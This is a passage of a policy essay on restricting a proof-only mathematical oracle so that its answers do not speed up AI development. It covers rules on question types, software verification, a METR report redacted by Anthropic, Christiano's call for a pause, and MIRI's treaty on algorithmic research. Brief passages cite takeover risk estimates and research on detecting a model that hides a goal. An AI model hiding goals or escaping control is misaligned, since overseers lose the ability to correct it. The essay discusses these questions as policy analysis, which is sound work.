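years of ordinary progress. With *g* = 3, a gain of 1.1 is worth about one month, and a gain of 3 is worth a year. With *g* = 10, Epoch AI's best guess, they are worth about two weeks and six months. Withholding an improvement of 10 per cent for five years therefore slows developers by a month at most, while everyone else who could have used the answer waits the full five years. A delay makes more sense for something as large as the transformer, if reviewers can recognise it.

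The results for the three questions are:

| Rule | Goldbach's conjecture | Best polynomial | Bound on learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded subfields | Passes | Probably passes | Blocked |
| Statements written in advance | Passes | Passes with a candidate | Passes only if users guess the bound |
| Short answers | Verdict without proof | Passes | Formula without proof |
| Human review | Passes | Passes unless reviewers know its use | Could go either way |

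Of the three, only the polynomial has been shown to help training, and it gets past every rule fairly easily. But its benefit was small in the longer training test. Larger improvements, such as a new network design, would be easier for a reviewer to notice, and the rule about prewritten statements would stop the oracle from suggesting them.

### Security proofs and alignment theory

Software security is one of the most valuable things a proof-only oracle could still provide. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result covers a library for RISC-V, an open processor design. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on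 any input up to a set size.

The proof-only rule allows a statement such as "no input of up to 1,000 bytes makes this program crash", because it is exact and users can write it before they ask anything. If a length limit blocked the proof, users could still receive a trusted checker's verdict on it. Verifying software used to be extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

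However, the rule would remove part of the project. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before it could prove a library safe, and a proof-only oracle can't offer a fix. Its users could ask for a proof that some input causes a crash, and the proof would often reveal the input. They would then have to repair the code themselves or use an ordinary coding agent.

Unfortunately, proofs of this kind also help with training. "This program never writes outside its memory" and "this kernel returns the same result as the old one" are both claims about what code does on every possible input, so a rule about the form of a question can't allow the first and forbid the second. The designer would have to judge what the code is for, or accept that a rule that allows proofs for safer software will also allow proofs for faster kernels. Accepting this seems reasonable, because better kernels can bring only a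 limited gain.

Alignment theory does worse under both rules about questions. AISI wants theorists to study debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge so that people can supervise answers they couldn't assess alone. Some proofs about debate show that honesty is the best strategy once training has reached an equilibrium, so they are of little use unless training reaches one. AISI asks whether learning theory can detect when this has happened, and whether some critical learning rate guarantees that it will. An oracle that refused questions about learning theory and optimisation would refuse both.

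The proof-only rule would allow AISI's questions in principle, but many of them ask researchers to find a definition first. For example, one asks for a measurable statistic that reveals whether a model is hiding a goal, and nobody can submit that as a theorem yet. Excluding subfields seems a particularly poor choice, because it would exclude much of the alignment theory but still allow FlashAttention.

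### Whether one restricted oracle matters

These restrictions work only if people can't get the same answers elsewhere, and at present they often can. General-purpose models produced both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 372 results. A company whose question the oracle refused could put it to one of those models and let an agent test the answer on the company's own chips. The restrictions would then inconvenience mathematicians without slowing AI development.

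The case for restricting the oracle anyway is strongest if it is far better than anything its users could otherwise reach. If it alone could supply a threefold gain, withholding that gain would delay AI development by about a year, assuming the slower rate of progress. But an AI company would probably own such an oracle and could use it for its own training, so a rule that binds only customers would not restrict the most important user.

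Acting alone also gains limited time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused AI development by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

The restrictions would matter much more if governments had stopped the development of general systems. A restricted oracle might then be one of the few powerful AIs that anyone could legally use, and its answers could be the main source of new algorithms. For now, the sceptics seem mostly right about a single oracle on an open market.

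### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

AI companies already treat some knowledge about algorithms and research as too sensitive to publish. Before METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, the two agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could also publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

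In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have helped outsiders judge how much good answers can speed up research when experiments are scarce. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full version.

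Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November 2026. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises the industry.

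Facts that help competitors train better models could speed up AI development as a whole, so publishing them may be hazardous. But the same facts are valuable trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or to protect its business. Anthropic can still use everything it removed from the report, so redaction slows only companies that don't have the information, and it protects Anthropic's lead whether or not it makes anyone safer. Confidential disclosure would at least let someone other than a competitor check the company's reasoning.

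### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published on 16 November, he argued that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a broader condition: the pause would last until both security and alignment are ready.

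Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. A company that built such a system might want to delay using it for safety reasons. But the delay would achieve little if the model, or the techniques for building it, leaked or were stolen in the meantime.

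Unlike redaction, not looking for an algorithm leaves a thief nothing to steal, but the company also gives up the benefit. For a restricted oracle, this would mean not asking certain questions even in private. Better security might also make a later pause easier, since a leading company could slow down without handing its methods to a rival.

The case for the proposal depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 would see a pause now as giving up cheaper and better AI for little reason. A pause would also require companies to trust one another, because each would gain by continuing in secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours something less drastic. According to White's letter, Amodei's proposals include a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so that people stay involved in AI development.

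### Restricting algorithmic research by treaty

MIRI wants governments to impose limits on everyone. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

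These limits would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would match one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Barnett's catalogue also suggests that sixteen H100s are plenty for many experiments. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore proposes restricting research as well as training.

The draft treaty's *Article VIII* defines restricted research mainly by what it would achieve. The definition covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable, or make AI cheaper to develop or use. It also covers training spread over many locations or suited to consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and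 nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

Defining research by its effect avoids some of the trouble with subject labels. The treaty would not cover Goldbach's conjecture, or the polynomial question when a mathematician asks it for its own sake. It would restrict the same polynomial once somebody proposed using it to improve a frontier model's optimiser. But an official would then have to predict the effect of the research, which is also difficult. The international body could revise the definitions as AI changed, which would help with new methods but leave researchers less certain about what they may do.

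An oracle might also accidentally find something restricted. Under *Article IX*, each country would set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, along with penalties for deliberate violations. A mathematician who received a faster training method as a by-product of another proof could then report it securely, but doing so would mean giving up a publication and perhaps a lot of money.

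Enforcement is the most obvious weakness. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories, but an algorithm can be sent by email. MIRI's plan relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and on the fact that few people can do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged how hard it is to verify compliance and to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI. A capable oracle would make enforcement harder, since anyone with access could do work that once took a rare expert.

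Restrictions would also do considerable harm to open science. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the Chinchilla constants because Hoffmann and colleagues had published a chart of their results. OpenAI withdrew or repaired some of its October proofs within days of publishing them. Secret research gets less of this scrutiny, and safety researchers outside the leading companies would have less to study. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, create some openings for authoritarian rule and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

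Someone who thinks that danger is much lower could reasonably reject the treaty and still support a few limits on the strongest oracles. These limits would be easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, because nobody can monitor what researchers are thinking about. Inspectors can find the chips that a large oracle runs on, and its operator can log every question.
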